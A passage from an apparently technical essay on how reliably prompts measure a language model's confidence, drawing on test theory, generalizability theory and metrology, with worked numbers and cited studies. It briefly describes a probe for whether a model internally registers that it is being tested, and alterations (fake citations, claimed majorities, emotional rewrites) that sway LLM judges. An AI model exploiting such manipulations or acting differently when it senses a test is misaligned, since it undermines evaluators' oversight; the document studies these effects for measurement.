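$$\rho = \frac{\sigma^2_\tau}{\sigma^2_\tau + \sigma^2_e}$$

Suppose that across a few hundred propositions, the true scores have a variance of 2.0 in log-odds and the errors have a variance of 3.0. The readings then have a variance of 5.0, and the reliability is 2.0/5.0 = .40. If two prompts are parallel, the correlation between their readings is also .40, because their covariance is 2.0 and each has a variance of 5.0. A researcher can therefore estimate reliability by correlating the readings from two parallel prompts, without knowing any true score.

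The meaning of a reliability coefficient depends on what the researcher repeats. Lee and Harris distinguish a coefficient of equivalence, the correlation between two forms of a test taken close together, from a coefficient of stability, the correlation between two sittings of the same form, and stress that the two are not interchangeable. Sending a model the identical prompt twice gives a coefficient of stability. Token confidence has almost no repeat noise, so this coefficient will be almost exactly 1 even if a slight rewording would greatly change how the propositions rank by confidence. High reliability across repeated runs therefore shows only that repeat noise is small.

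A reliability of .40 is easier to interpret when converted to an error for a single reading. The standard error of measurement is the standard deviation of the errors, which equals the standard deviation of the readings times $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. Here it is $\sqrt{5.0 \times .60}$, or about 1.73. For a reading of 0.4, the range within one standard error is −1.33 to 2.13, or .21 to .89 in probabilities.

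### The Spearman–Brown formula

Averaging over parallel prompts reduces the error variance and leaves the true-score variance alone. With $k$ prompts and uncorrelated errors, the error variance of the average is $\sigma^2_e/k$, so its reliability is

$$\rho_k = \frac{\sigma^2_\tau}{\sigma^2_\tau + \sigma^2_e/k} = \frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which Spearman and Brown both published in 1910. They wanted to estimate the reliability of an exam that pupils had taken only once, by correlating scores on one half with scores on the other and then correcting for each half being shorter than the full exam. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on evaluating AI systems, gives the version for any number of forms.

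With a single-prompt reliability of .40 and five prompts, the formula gives

$$\rho_5 = \frac{5 \times .40}{1 + 4 \times .40} = \frac{2.0}{2.6} \approx .77$$

The variances give the same answer, since the error variance falls from 3.0 to 0.6 and 2.0/(2.0 + 0.6) is .77. The standard error falls from 1.73 to 0.77.

| Number of prompts | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the average | .40 | .57 | .77 | .87 | .93 |

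The returns diminish quickly. Going from one prompt to five adds .37, and going from five to ten adds only .10. To find how many prompts a target reliability $\rho^*$ requires, we can rearrange the formula:

$$k = \frac{\rho^*(1-\rho)}{\rho\,(1-\rho^*)}$$

A target of .90 needs .90 × .60/(.40 × .10) = 13.5, so fourteen prompts.

The formula also works for prompts that differ by constant offsets, as long as every proposition goes through the same prompts, because the offsets then add the same amount to every proposition's average. If the researcher picks a prompt at random for each proposition, the offsets become part of the error. Suppose half the prompts are neutral and half are leading, and the two kinds differ by 1.0. The offsets then add 0.25 to the variance, and the reliability of a single reading drops from .40 to 2.0/5.25, or .38.

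### Adding 1 to every reading

Suppose every prompt in the population raises every log-odds reading by 1. We can see the effect on the correlation with just two prompts and three propositions.

| | A | B | C | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt | −1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Second prompt | −0.5 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| First prompt, plus 1 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Second prompt, plus 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 |

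Before the shift, the first prompt's readings lie −1.5, 0 and +1.5 from their mean, and the second prompt's lie −1.0, −0.5 and +1.5 from theirs. The shift raises each mean by 1 along with the readings, so these distances stay the same. Variances, covariances and correlations depend only on the distances. The correlation therefore remains .94, and the reliability, a ratio of variances, is also unchanged. In probability, however, the first prompt's readings have risen from .27, .62 and .88 to .50, .82 and .95.

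Researchers therefore cannot use reliability or correlations between prompts to detect an offset that all the prompts share. Different offsets are easy to see because they make the prompts' means differ, but a shared offset shifts every mean by the same amount, and researchers have no unshifted mean to compare them with.

A bias can even increase reliability. Lee and Harris point out that if a bias varies from person to person and a reliability coefficient takes this variation into account, the variation counts as true-score variance. Suppose a model agrees too readily with flattering claims, whatever the prompt. In the example with a total variance of 5.0, let 2.0 come from differences in credence, 1.0 from differences in how flattering the claims are, and 2.0 from errors that differ between prompts. If credence and flattery are unrelated, two prompts will correlate at (2.0 + 1.0)/5.0 =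 .60, although credence accounts for only .40 of the variance.

### How well different prompts agree in practice

The most direct test of whether confidence prompts are interchangeable had a discouraging result. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) put factual and mathematical questions to five Qwen2.5 models, the largest with seven billion parameters, and asked for confidence in three formats. The first was a whole number from 0 to 100. The second was one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea", which the researchers converted to fixed probabilities. The third was a choice between answering and passing, with 1 point for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass.

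Before seeing the data, Ghosh and colleagues decided that if verbalized confidence reflects a stable property of the model, each pair of formats should have a rank correlation of at least .60. (A rank correlation is 1 if two formats put the questions in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.) All three correlations were far below .60.

| Pair of formats | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Number and label | .126 |
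| Number and answer-or-pass | −.069 |
| Label and answer-or-pass | .247 |

The negative figure is small, but its 95% confidence interval (−.111 to −.030) excludes zero. Congeneric prompts with uncorrelated errors should not produce a negative figure, because their covariance is $b_j b_k \sigma^2_\tau$, which is positive whenever the stretches $b_j$ and $b_k$ are positive.

Part of the explanation is a ceiling effect. Of the 15,000 answers in the number format, 13,121 had a stated confidence of 90 or more. When a model gives nearly every question a number in the nineties, its readings vary too little to correlate strongly with those from another format, even if both reflect the same credence. The answer-or-pass format is also limited, because it has only two values and cannot separate a credence of .70 from one of .99.

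The ceiling does not explain everything, though. Under the scoring rule, a model with credence $p$ has an expected score of $p - 2(1-p) = 3p - 2$ points from answering, so it should answer whenever $p$ is above two-thirds. At a credence of .90, the expected gain is 0.7 points. Yet the models passed on 26.8% of the questions where they had stated 90 or more. Either the stated numbers were too high, or the models did not choose in the way the scoring rule rewards. The labels also agreed only weakly with the choices to answer or pass, although neither format uses the 0-to-100 scale.

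Requests for a percentage, a label and a bet differ in kind, although Ghosh and colleagues describe their templates as slightly different. Milder changes of wording reduce agreement much less. In *Look It Up*, a study of web search in language models with experiments from August 2026, Kale (2026) asked models for a confidence score between 0 and 1 in two ways, either to rate their confidence in the answer or to accompany the answer with a confidence score. Over 100 factual questions, the two sets of scores correlated at .85 for GPT-5 and .88 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 without web search, and at .84 and .86 with it. If the two wordings are parallel, these correlations are the reliability of a single prompt, and averaging the two scores would raise a reliability of .85 to about .92. But the correlations would be just as high if one wording had added the same amount to every score.

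In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models with ten rewordings of the instruction to answer, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". They kept the question fixed and compared confidence only where the rewordings led to equivalent answers. They defined robustness as 1 minus the average standard deviation of a question's confidence across the prompts, which is not a correlation. Verbalized confidence scored .99 on a set of science questions and .98 on PopQA, a set of factual questions. A score of .98 means that the readings typically varied by about .02.

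An error standard deviation of .02 is compatible with high or low reliability. If the questions' true scores have a standard deviation of .10, the reliability is .01/(.01 + .0004), or .96. If the model's confidence is close to .95 on every question, and the true scores have a standard deviation of only .02, the reliability is .50. A model whose confidence was always exactly .95 would be perfectly robust, but the correlation between its readings would be undefined because they would not vary.

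Xia and colleagues also found a large error that was the same under every rewording. On PopQA, verbalized confidence differed from the actual rate of correct answers by .61 on average, while rewording the instruction moved it by about .02. A model may believe its wrong answers, so its stated confidence could differ from its accuracy without differing from its credence. But averaging over the ten rewordings would have left the gap from accuracy almost unchanged.

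The three studies suggest that confidence is fairly stable when researchers reword one request and unstable when they make a different kind of request. They don't show how much of this difference comes from the formats, because the format study used small models, Kale tested much more capable ones, and none of the studies compared mild rewordings with different formats on the same models. A high correlation between confidence scores from near-copies of a prompt is weak evidence that those scores would agree with scores from a very different prompt.

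### The set of propositions matters too

Reliability also depends on which propositions the researcher chooses. If the error variance is 3.0 and the model treats the propositions much alike, with a true-score variance of 0.2, the reliability is 0.2/3.2, or .06. With the same error variance and a mixture of obvious truths, obvious falsehoods and uncertain claims, whose true-score variance is 12, the reliability is 12/15, or .80. The model, the prompts and the standard error of a single reading (1.73) are the same in both cases.

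*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) demonstrates this with a language model that marks answers. The study concerns marking rather than confidence, but Zhu knew the correct mark for every item, an advantage that confidence studies lack. Zhu constructed 210 short answers to science questions and gave each question a checklist of ten claims. The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, labelled each claim as present in or absent from the answer. Its output was usable for 180 answers.

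The reliability statistic was KR-20, a coefficient for yes-or-no items. With $K$ items,

$$\text{KR-20} = \frac{K}{K-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)}{s^2}\right)$$

where $p_j$ is the proportion of answers that receive a yes on item $j$ and $s^2$ is the variance of the total scores. If the items are unrelated, the variance of the totals is just the sum of the item variances, and KR-20 is about zero. If answers that get a yes on one item tend to get a yes on the others, the totals spread out and the coefficient rises.

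KR-20 was .5223 on the judge's verdicts and .5231 on the correct verdicts, which contain no marking errors. Both values were low because the claims in the constructed answers were only weakly related to one another, so the low value on the judge's verdicts is not evidence that the judge was unreliable.

In simulations, Zhu kept the judge's error rate at the observed 4.72% and varied how much the answers differed in the proportion of claims they contained. KR-20 was .01 when every answer had the same chance of containing a claim, and it rose to .68 when the chances differed widely. KR-20 could also be nearly the same for judges with different error rates. It was .451 for a judge that erred on 10% of verdicts and .457 for one that erred on 20% but judged a more varied set of answers.

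The values .5223 and .5231 were so close partly by luck. Independent errors by the judge would have lowered KR-20 to about .470, but its errors clustered within answers and questions, which raised the coefficient again, much as a quirk shared by several prompts would raise the correlation between them. The judge was also too lenient. It accepted 10.4% of the claims that were missing from an answer and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present, so its totals were about half a claim too high on average, an error that KR-20 did not reveal.

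Zhu recommends also computing the coefficient on the correct verdicts, to show what a perfect marker would score. Researchers who study credence have no list of correct credences, so they cannot do this. They can instead report the spread of the readings and the standard error of measurement next to the reliability, so readers can tell whether a low reliability comes from noisy prompts or from a narrow set of propositions.

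### Dividing the error among its sources

Classical test theory puts everything other than the true score into one error term, so a researcher can't tell from a low reliability whether to send each prompt more often or to write more prompts. Generalizability theory divides the error among its sources, called facets. Prompts could be one facet and repeated runs another. In *Some Perspectives on Inconsistencies Among Measurement Models*, Brennan (2004) describes the theory as a union of classical theory with the analysis of variance, which separates the effects of several conditions in one experiment. The psychologist Lee Cronbach began the work in 1957, and his team's book on the new theory appeared in 1972.

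For confidence readings, we can write the reading of proposition $i$ from prompt $j$ on run $r$ as

$$X_{ijr} = \mu + p_i + w_j + (pw)_{ij} + e_{ijr}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean, $p_i$ is how far proposition $i$ lies above or below it, and $w_j$ is how far prompt $j$ shifts all propositions relative to the other prompts. The interaction $(pw)_{ij}$ is any further effect of prompt $j$ on proposition $i$, and $e_{ijr}$ is repeat noise. The interaction is zero when prompts are essentially tau-equivalent. It is nonzero when a prompt changes the order of the propositions or stretches their scores, since stretching moves extreme propositions further than moderate ones.

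As Lee and Harris explain, the theory treats prompts as "randomly parallel", meaning that they are random draws from a stated population. It does not require them to be parallel. The results hold for that population of prompts, which the researcher has to choose.

An analysis has two stages. A generalizability study estimates the variance that each term contributes, and a decision study uses these estimates to predict the reliability of designs that nobody has yet run. With $k$ prompts and $n$ runs of each, the generalizability coefficient, which plays the part of reliability, is

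$$G = \frac{\sigma^2_p}{\sigma^2_p + \sigma^2_{pw}/k + \sigma^2_e/(kn)}$$

Suppose the error variance of 3.0 in the earlier example consists of 2.4 from the interaction and 0.6 from repeat noise. One run of one prompt gives a coefficient of 2.0/5.0, or .40, as before. A researcher who can make five calls per proposition could send the same prompt five times. The repeat noise shrinks to 0.12 but the interaction stays at 2.4, so the coefficient is 2.0/4.52, or .44. Even unlimited runs of that prompt would raise it only to 2.0/4.4, or .45. Sending five different prompts once each divides both error components by five, which gives 2.0/2.6, or .77.

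This coefficient concerns the order of the propositions, so it does not include the prompt effect $w_j$. Brennan distinguishes this relative error from absolute error, which also includes the variance of $w_j$. A researcher needs absolute error when the level of a score matters, such as whether a credence is .60 or .80. Even absolute error excludes an offset that every prompt shares, because that offset becomes part of the constant $\mu$ and adds nothing to any of the variances.

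### Evidence from preferences and probes

Two recent studies of language models, neither about confidence, used this method and found large interactions. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) is about model preferences. Hung asked eight models about 15 outcomes, such as being shut down or losing memory between conversations, using five prompt formats and five repetitions. One format made the model choose between two outcomes, another asked it to predict its own choice, and a third asked for the rate at which it would trade one outcome for another. The other two offered points at a rising penalty, stated in numbers in one and in words in the other, and recorded where the model stopped collecting them. The main analysis covers five models because the other three, including Claude, gave too many unusable answers.

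Hung wanted to know how well the formats agree on what is distinctive in each model's ranking of the outcomes. The part of that ranking which holds across formats had a variance of .0279. The part which changes with the format had a variance of .1963, and variation between repetitions added .3279. With five formats and five repetitions of each, the coefficient is

$$G = \frac{.0279}{.0279 + .1963/5 + .3279/25} = \frac{.0279}{.08028} \approx .348$$

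For the coefficient to reach .80, the error variance has to fall to a quarter of .0279, or .006975. One format with five repetitions has an error variance of .1963 + .3279/5 = .26188, so reaching .80 would take .26188/.006975 = 37.5 formats, or 38 in practice. Doubling the repetitions from five to ten would raise the coefficient only from .348 to .378, whereas doubling the formats would raise it to .516.

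The figure of 38 holds only if further formats are like random draws from the same population as the first five. The correlations between formats suggest that it matters which ones the researcher adds. The forced choice and the model's prediction of its own choice ranked the outcomes almost identically, with a correlation of .99, and the two formats with a rising cost correlated at .86. But the forced choice correlated at only .01 with the numerical version of the rising cost and at −.29 with the verbal one. Hung cautions that a mistake in the direction of the verbal scale could also have produced the negative correlation. The pattern resembles the one for confidence, where close rewordings agree and different formats do not. Thirty-eight variations on the forced choice would agree closely with one another, but this would not show that any other format agrees with them.

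*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) examines a measure of whether a model's internal activity reflects that it is being tested. To build the measure, researchers compare the model's activity on prompts that announce a test with that on prompts that look like ordinary use. They then score how well this difference separates new test cases from ordinary requests, and compare scores across models. Noël wrote six prompts of each kind, combined them into 36 pairs and applied every pair to four Qwen2.5 models. The correlation between score and model size was .94 with one choice of prompts and −.82 with another.

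With a single pair of prompts, the generalizability coefficient for comparing the models was .018. An unlimited number of items would raise it only to .021, while an unlimited number of prompts would raise it to .541. More items barely help because most of the error comes from an interaction between models and prompts. The ranking of the models changes with the pair of prompts, and adding items only makes the estimate of each ranking more precise. These estimates are based on four models. When Noël repeated the analysis on two other families, the coefficients varied considerably, but the interaction with prompts was again larger than the interaction with items.

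If confidence behaves similarly, a researcher could ask two models 10,000 questions each through one prompt and get a precise estimate of the difference in their confidence that another prompt would reverse. The figures for preferences and probes do not establish how large the interaction is for confidence. Measuring it requires running every proposition through every prompt. For verbalized confidence, each combination also needs more than one run, because with a single run the researcher cannot separate the interaction from repeat noise.

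## Systematic and random error in metrology

Reliability and generalizability theory cannot reveal an offset that every reading shares. Metrologists, who study measurement, can find such an offset by measuring something whose value is already known and comparing the reading with that value. To do the same for a model's credence, a researcher would need a proposition for which the model's credence is already known.

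### Trueness and precision

The *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (VIM; OIML, 2012), the field's standard dictionary, defines systematic error as the component of measurement error that stays constant or varies predictably over repeated measurements, and random error as the component that varies unpredictably. If a 70-kilogram person steps on a bathroom scale three times and it shows 71.9, 72.0 and 72.1, the systematic error is about 2 kilograms and the random errors are about −0.1, 0 and +0.1.

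Trueness is how close the average of infinitely many repeated measurements comes to a reference value, and precision is how close the measurements come to one another. A bathroom scale that is off by the same amount every time has good precision and poor trueness. ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2023), known as ISO 5725, uses "accuracy" to cover both. Statisticians had long called a lack of trueness "bias", but some doctors and lawyers objected to that word, which led to the more positive term "trueness".

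OIML defines random error as the difference between a measurement and the average of infinitely many repeated measurements. That average is Lord and Novick's true score, so what they call "error" is what metrologists call random error. Their theory has no counterpart to systematic error, which is the difference between the true score and a reference value.

### Repeating under the same or different conditions

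The variation among repeated measurements depends on which conditions stay fixed. ISO describes two extremes, repeatability and reproducibility conditions, with intermediate conditions between them. All three have rough equivalents for language models.

| Conditions | In a laboratory | With a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Same method, operator, equipment and place, within a short time | The identical prompt, sent again with the same model and settings |
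| Intermediate | Same method and place over months, perhaps with new operators or calibrations | The identical prompt, sent over months while the company updates its software |
| Reproducibility | Same method, but different laboratories, operators and equipment | The same request in different words |

Under reproducibility conditions, different laboratories all follow the same method. Asking a language model for a probability in ten different wordings is like having ten laboratories follow one method, whereas asking it to bet on its answer is closer to using a new method. So when Ghosh and colleagues found that numbers, labels and bets agreed only weakly, they were comparing methods as much as prompts.

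If a confidence reading changes by .01 when a researcher resends the same prompt but by .15 when the researcher rewords it, the reading has good repeatability and poor reproducibility.

### An equation with four terms

For one proposition, we can write the reading from prompt $j$ on run $r$ as

$$X_{jr} = c + d + w_j + e_{jr}$$

or, in words,

$$\text{reading} = \text{credence} + \text{shared offset} + \text{prompt offset} + \text{repeat noise}$$

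The prompt offsets $w_j$ average to zero over the prompt population because the shared offset $d$ includes any error common to all prompts. ISO similarly divides a laboratory's bias into the bias of the method, which all laboratories share, and a component specific to that laboratory.

Suppose the credence in the running example is 0.4 in log-odds and the population consists of the six prompts in equal shares. Their average is 0.9, so the shared offset is 0.5. Prompt 4 averages 1.2, so its prompt offset is 1.2 − 0.9 = 0.3. If one run of prompt 4 gives 1.3, the repeat noise on that run is 0.1:

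$$1.3 = 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.1$$

The researcher sees only the 1.3. Sending prompt 4 a thousand times averages out the noise, and the mean settles at 1.2. The scatter around 1.2 shows how large the repeat noise is, but the researcher still can't tell how much of the 1.2 is credence and how much is offset.

Sending all six prompts many times gives averages of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6. Subtracting the overall mean of 0.9 gives the prompt offsets, which are −0.7, −0.5, −0.3, +0.3, +0.5 and +0.7. The researcher still cannot tell how much of the 0.9 is credence, $c$, and how much is shared offset, $d$. More prompts from the same population cannot separate the two, because every reading includes them only as the sum $c + d$.

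| Design | The average approaches | The design exposes | Still hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt, many runs | $c + d + w_j$ | Repeat noise | Prompt offset and shared offset |
| Many prompts, many runs of each | $c + d$ | Repeat noise and prompt offsets | Shared offset |
| Many prompts, many runs, known credence | $c + d$, with $c$ known | All the errors | Nothing |

Prompts of a new kind would change the average, but they would also change the population and therefore the shared offset. If six such prompts average 0.5, the researcher learns that the two sets have different shared offsets, but not how large either offset is.

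The same prompt offset can be systematic in one study and random in another. A researcher who uses only prompt 4 gets an extra 0.3 in every reading, which is a systematic error by OIML's definition. A researcher who draws a prompt at random for each reading gets +0.3 on some draws and −0.7 or +0.5 on others, so the offset becomes part of a random error that shrinks with averaging. But OIML's definition also covers errors that vary predictably, so the error is still systematic to the extent that someone who knows which prompts are leading can predict which readings will be high.

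### Finding an offset with a reference standard

The owner can check the bathroom scale by putting a certified 20-kilogram weight on it. If the scale shows 22, its error at that weight is +2 kilograms, and the owner can subtract 2 from later readings. The certified weight is a reference standard. Because $c$ is known, $d$ can be calculated from the sum.

If the standard weight could be off by 0.1 kilograms, so could every reading corrected with it. ISO also notes that a method's bias can differ from one level to another. A scale that reads 2 kilograms too high at 20 kilograms might read 7 kilograms too high at 70, so a careful owner would check it with several weights. Confidence likewise needs standards at several levels, such as .20, .50 and .90, because a prompt that stretches log-odds away from zero would cause no error at .50, where the log-odds are zero.

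A standard must also affect the instrument in the same way as ordinary samples do, a property metrologists call commutability. A bathroom scale responds to an iron weight and a person in the same way, but a blood analyser may respond differently to a processed reference sample and to fresh blood. A correction based on the reference sample would then be wrong for patients' blood.

Sometimes an instrument changes the thing it measures. OIML gives the example of a voltmeter that draws current from a battery and so lowers its voltage. If a 9-volt battery has an internal resistance of 100 ohms, a voltmeter with a resistance of 900 ohms will read 9 × 900/1,000 = 8.1 volts. An electrician who knows both resistances can calculate the original 9 volts from that reading. A prompt may also change the model's state while measuring it, but researchers have no comparable formula to correct for the change.

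For fields without an obvious standard, ISO allows an accepted reference value to be a value from scientific theory, one assigned by a national or international organisation after experiments, or a consensus value from collaborative experiments. If none of these is available, the reference value can be the mean of a specified population of measurements. For a language model, that mean is the true score over a prompt population. A researcher who uses it as the reference sets the shared offset to zero by definition, as Lord and Novick do.

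### From error to uncertainty

Metrologists traditionally kept systematic and random errors apart and had no rule for combining them, so they usually reported an upper limit on the total. In 1980, a recommendation of the International Committee for Weights and Measures proposed expressing both as variances and adding them. JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), generally known as the GUM (from its subtitle, *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement*), sets out this approach. (JCGM is the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, which also prepares the VIM.)

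Under the Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement (GUM), people should correct for the significant systematic effects they know of and include the uncertainty of those corrections in the uncertainty of the result. They can evaluate each component of uncertainty in either of two ways. A Type A evaluation uses the statistics of repeated measurements, and a Type B evaluation uses any other information, such as a calibration certificate, published values or experience with the instrument.

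Type A and Type B describe how someone evaluates an uncertainty, though people often take them to be new names for random and systematic error. *Systematic error*, a glossary entry by the calibration equipment maker Beamex, notes that either method can be used to evaluate a systematic error. For example, a researcher who measures a prompt offset by comparing many prompts makes a Type A evaluation, even though the offset would be a systematic error in a study that used only one prompt.

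Suppose we treat the six prompts in the running example as random draws from a larger population. The standard error of their mean, a Type A component, is about 0.24. Suppose also that the researcher, from experience with similar models, puts the standard uncertainty of the shared offset at 0.50, a Type B component. The combined uncertainty is

$$\sqrt{0.24^2 + 0.50^2} \approx 0.55$$

With 600 prompts instead of six, the Type A component falls to about 0.02, but the combined uncertainty is still 0.50. If the mean stays at 0.9 and the researcher considers the offset equally likely to be negative or positive, the range within one standard uncertainty is 0.4 to 1.4, or .60 to .80 as probabilities. A researcher who reported only the Type A component would give a range of about .71 to .72.

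The 0.50 is a judgement, and a poor judgement gives a misleading range. But including this value puts the shared offset into the reported result, where a reader can question it.

### Whether metrology needs true values

Metrologists disagree about whether a quantity has a single true value. The traditional view, which OIML calls the Error Approach, holds that it does, but that nobody can know this value in practice. On the newer Uncertainty Approach, the description of a quantity always leaves out some detail, so a set of true values fits it. For example, "the length of this steel rod" fits several lengths because the rod is longer at 23°C than at 20°C. Specifying the temperature narrows the set, but no description narrows it to one value. Metrologists call the remaining spread definitional uncertainty, and the uncertainty of a measurement cannot be smaller than this.

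The GUM takes definitional uncertainty to be negligible, so the measured quantity has an essentially unique value. It treats the word "true" as redundant, since the true value of a length is just the length. The International Electrotechnical Commission goes further by describing the aim of measurement without true values. In its approach, the validity of a result depends heavily on the instrument's calibration, and people check whether results are compatible with one another.

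OIML's vocabulary does not choose between these views, but keeps the term "true value" because it is common and important. The debate continued in comments on a 2023 draft of the next edition (JCGM, 2023), where one reader asked whether a true value is always unique and the working group agreed to delete "unique". A later draft, ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), open for voting from April to July 2026, defines error and trueness relative to reference values. It treats true values as a special case of these, which accommodates both views.

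Definitional uncertainty could be large for credence. The phrase "the model's credence that Fincher directed *Fight Club*" leaves open whether the model has reasoned about the question and which standing instructions from the company precede the question. If the model's credence is .60 before reasoning and .80 after, both values fit the phrase, and averaging them would not make the phrase more exact. The researcher has to specify the model's state, as an engineer measuring a rod's length specifies its temperature.

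A researcher who gives up true values still needs a reference standard. The electrotechnical approach relies on calibrated instruments, and nobody has calibrated a confidence prompt against a known credence. Without that calibration, the researcher cannot tell whether a reading of .71 is too high.

### What could be a standard for credence

One candidate is a question whose probability is stated in the prompt. An example is "A bag holds 70 red balls and 30 white ones, and someone draws one at random. Is it true that the ball is red?" The reference value is .70, or 0.85 in log-odds. If the average reading across the prompt population is 1.39, a probability of .80, the estimated shared offset is 1.39 − 0.85 = 0.54. Subtracting this offset from the 0.9 in the running example gives 0.36, a probability of .59.

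This correction assumes that the model's credence equals the stated chance. If the model misreads the question or treats it as a trick, its credence may be 0.80, and then the 0.54 is not a measurement error.

It also assumes that the same process produces this reading and the readings for ordinary questions. A model asked for a percentage can calculate 70% from the counts in the prompt and report it, without drawing on whatever produces its confidence about film directors. A perfect score would then be no evidence that the offset is zero elsewhere. The researcher could make the calculation harder, for example by asking for the chance of at least one red ball in two draws with replacement (1 − .30 × .30 = .91), but the measured error would then combine arithmetic mistakes with the offset.

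Commutability is the greatest worry. Training may have taught a model to hedge about living people or medical claims but not about balls in a bag. A leading prompt may also influence the model less on a question it can answer by calculation. In either case, the offset on the bag question would be the wrong one to subtract from the model's confidence on other questions.

The other candidate is a content-free input. Chemists measure a blank, a sample without the substance of interest, and subtract its reading from their other measurements. The equivalent here is to replace the proposition with "N/A", as in "Is it true that N/A?" Since there is nothing to believe or disbelieve, the researcher takes the correct reading to be .50, or 0 in log-odds, and attributes any departure from it to the prompt.

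Suppose "N/A" reads 0.2 on the neutral prompts and 1.2 on the leading ones. Subtracting these from the averages of 0.4 and 1.4 gives 0.2 in both cases, a probability of .55. This agreement suggests that the blank has captured the difference between the two kinds of wording, but it does not support choosing a probability of .50 as the correct reading for the blank. A model might have learned that most statements people put to it are true, so that its proper reading for an unspecified statement is 0.3. Both corrected values should then be 0.5, and they would still agree.

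The method also assumes that "N/A" is free of content and that a prompt shifts the reading for a blank as much as the reading for a real claim. The model might treat "N/A" as a mistake, a refusal or something false. A researcher can check this by trying several blanks, such as "[blank]" and a string of random letters. If the readings differ, the correction depends on an arbitrary choice of blank.

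The two methods rest on different assumptions, so the difference between their results can give a rough idea of how uncertain the correction is. In these invented examples, the bag question gives a shared offset of 0.54 and the blanks give 0.7 (the average of 0.2 and 1.2), a difference of 0.16. However, both methods could be wrong in the same direction.

### Shifts measured against a noise floor

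Without a standard, a researcher can still measure how far a change in the prompt moves the reading. If the change doesn't affect the credence, subtracting one reading from the other cancels both the credence and the shared offset, leaving the difference between the two prompt offsets plus repeat noise. To judge whether the difference between the readings is more than noise, the researcher needs a noise floor, which is how far readings move when nothing in the prompt changes.

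In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) measured such a floor for typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer without writing text. They used eight of these models as judges that pick the better of two answers, and compared them with seven ordinary language models. Each judge received 972 original prompts twice and 13,251 altered prompts once. The alterations included swapping the answers, adding an invented citation, rewriting an answer in an emotional tone, and adding a sentence such as "90% of people believe that Assistant B is better".

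For each prompt $i$, let $p_i$ be the probability that the judge gives to the answer the alteration targets, $p'_i$ the probability when the same prompt goes out again, and $\hat{p}_i$ the probability after the alteration. Over $N$ altered prompts, the mean shift and the noise floor are

$$\Delta p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (\hat{p}_i - p_i), \qquad \sigma_0 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i |p'_i - p_i|$$

The noise floor was .003 for the median typed model, but about .10 for one called Solar Decide. Four kinds of alteration (citations, order, claimed majorities and tone) each moved the median model's probability by more than .10 on 19 to 24% of prompts without changing the verdict. Noise of .003 cannot explain movements that large.

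The two formulas are not quite comparable because positive and negative shifts cancel in $\Delta p$ but not in $\sigma_0$. If Solar's readings moved up or down at random by about .10, the mean shift over 439 prompts would typically be less than .01. A mean shift of .05 could therefore be a real effect for Solar, even though it is half the noise floor.

Lukassen and colleagues calculated an excess, the share of verdicts that change after an alteration minus the share that change when the judge gets the same prompt again. They counted a judge as biased on a test if the excess was clearly above 5 percentage points. By this rule, each typed model was biased on three to eight of the twelve tests. An emotional rewrite of the better answer cut a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. The median typed model looked more robust than the median 2026 language model on eight of eleven tests by the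 raw share of changed verdicts, but on only three by the excess, because language models change more verdicts by chance.

But some of these shifts may be changes in credence. A 90% majority would be evidence if the claim were true, and Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that an emotional rewrite can make an answer less clear as well as change its tone. Shifts caused by swapping the answers are easier to identify as error, because order has no bearing on quality. Order biased all eight typed models, even though every judge was told to ignore it. Asking in both orders and averaging the results cancels this bias without a reference standard, much as weighing an object in each pan of a balance cancels a difference between the arms.

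In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) reported that random changes to text had a systematic effect on how it was judged. Four judges read 3,822 short replies to questions such as which of two named employees "lacked the stamina", and decided whether each reply picked one of the two people or neither. They read the replies first clean and then with typing errors in about 30% of the words.

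| Judge | From "neither" to a person | From a person to "neither" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 240 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 112 | 20 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 31 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 24 |

Llama, the judge, gave a verdict of "neither" on about 2,110 clean replies and a verdict for a person on about 1,710. Typing errors changed 11% of the "neither" verdicts and only 0.1% of the others. These figures measure a shift from the judge's verdicts on the clean replies rather than a loss of accuracy, because those verdicts may have been wrong.

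Ryu and colleagues did not resend identical prompts to measure repeat noise, the variation in a model's verdicts when the prompt stays the same. The three open models always chose the most likely token, which should make repeat noise practically zero, so their changed verdicts can be attributed to the typing errors. Repeat noise is not guaranteed to be this low for GPT-5.4, so its 30 and 24 changes may include some. The difference between 30 and 24 is in any case too small to distinguish from chance.

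Ryu and colleagues tested whether Llama's result depended on which words were corrupted. They generated four random versions of the same mixture of typing errors, informal spelling and missing punctuation. In each version, between 253 and 288 replies changed from "neither" to a person, and at most four changed in the other direction. The share of replies that chose a person therefore rose by 6.5 to 7.5 percentage points.

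## Bias, variance and what averaging over prompts can remove

Averaging over more prompts reduces the variance in the error but leaves the bias. The standard bias-variance decomposition gives the size of each once the researcher has chosen a target, the value the readings ought to have.

### Splitting the squared error

Let $T$ be the target, $X$ the reading from a prompt drawn at random from the prompt population, and $m$ the mean reading. The error of one reading is

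$$X - T = (X - m) + (m - T)$$

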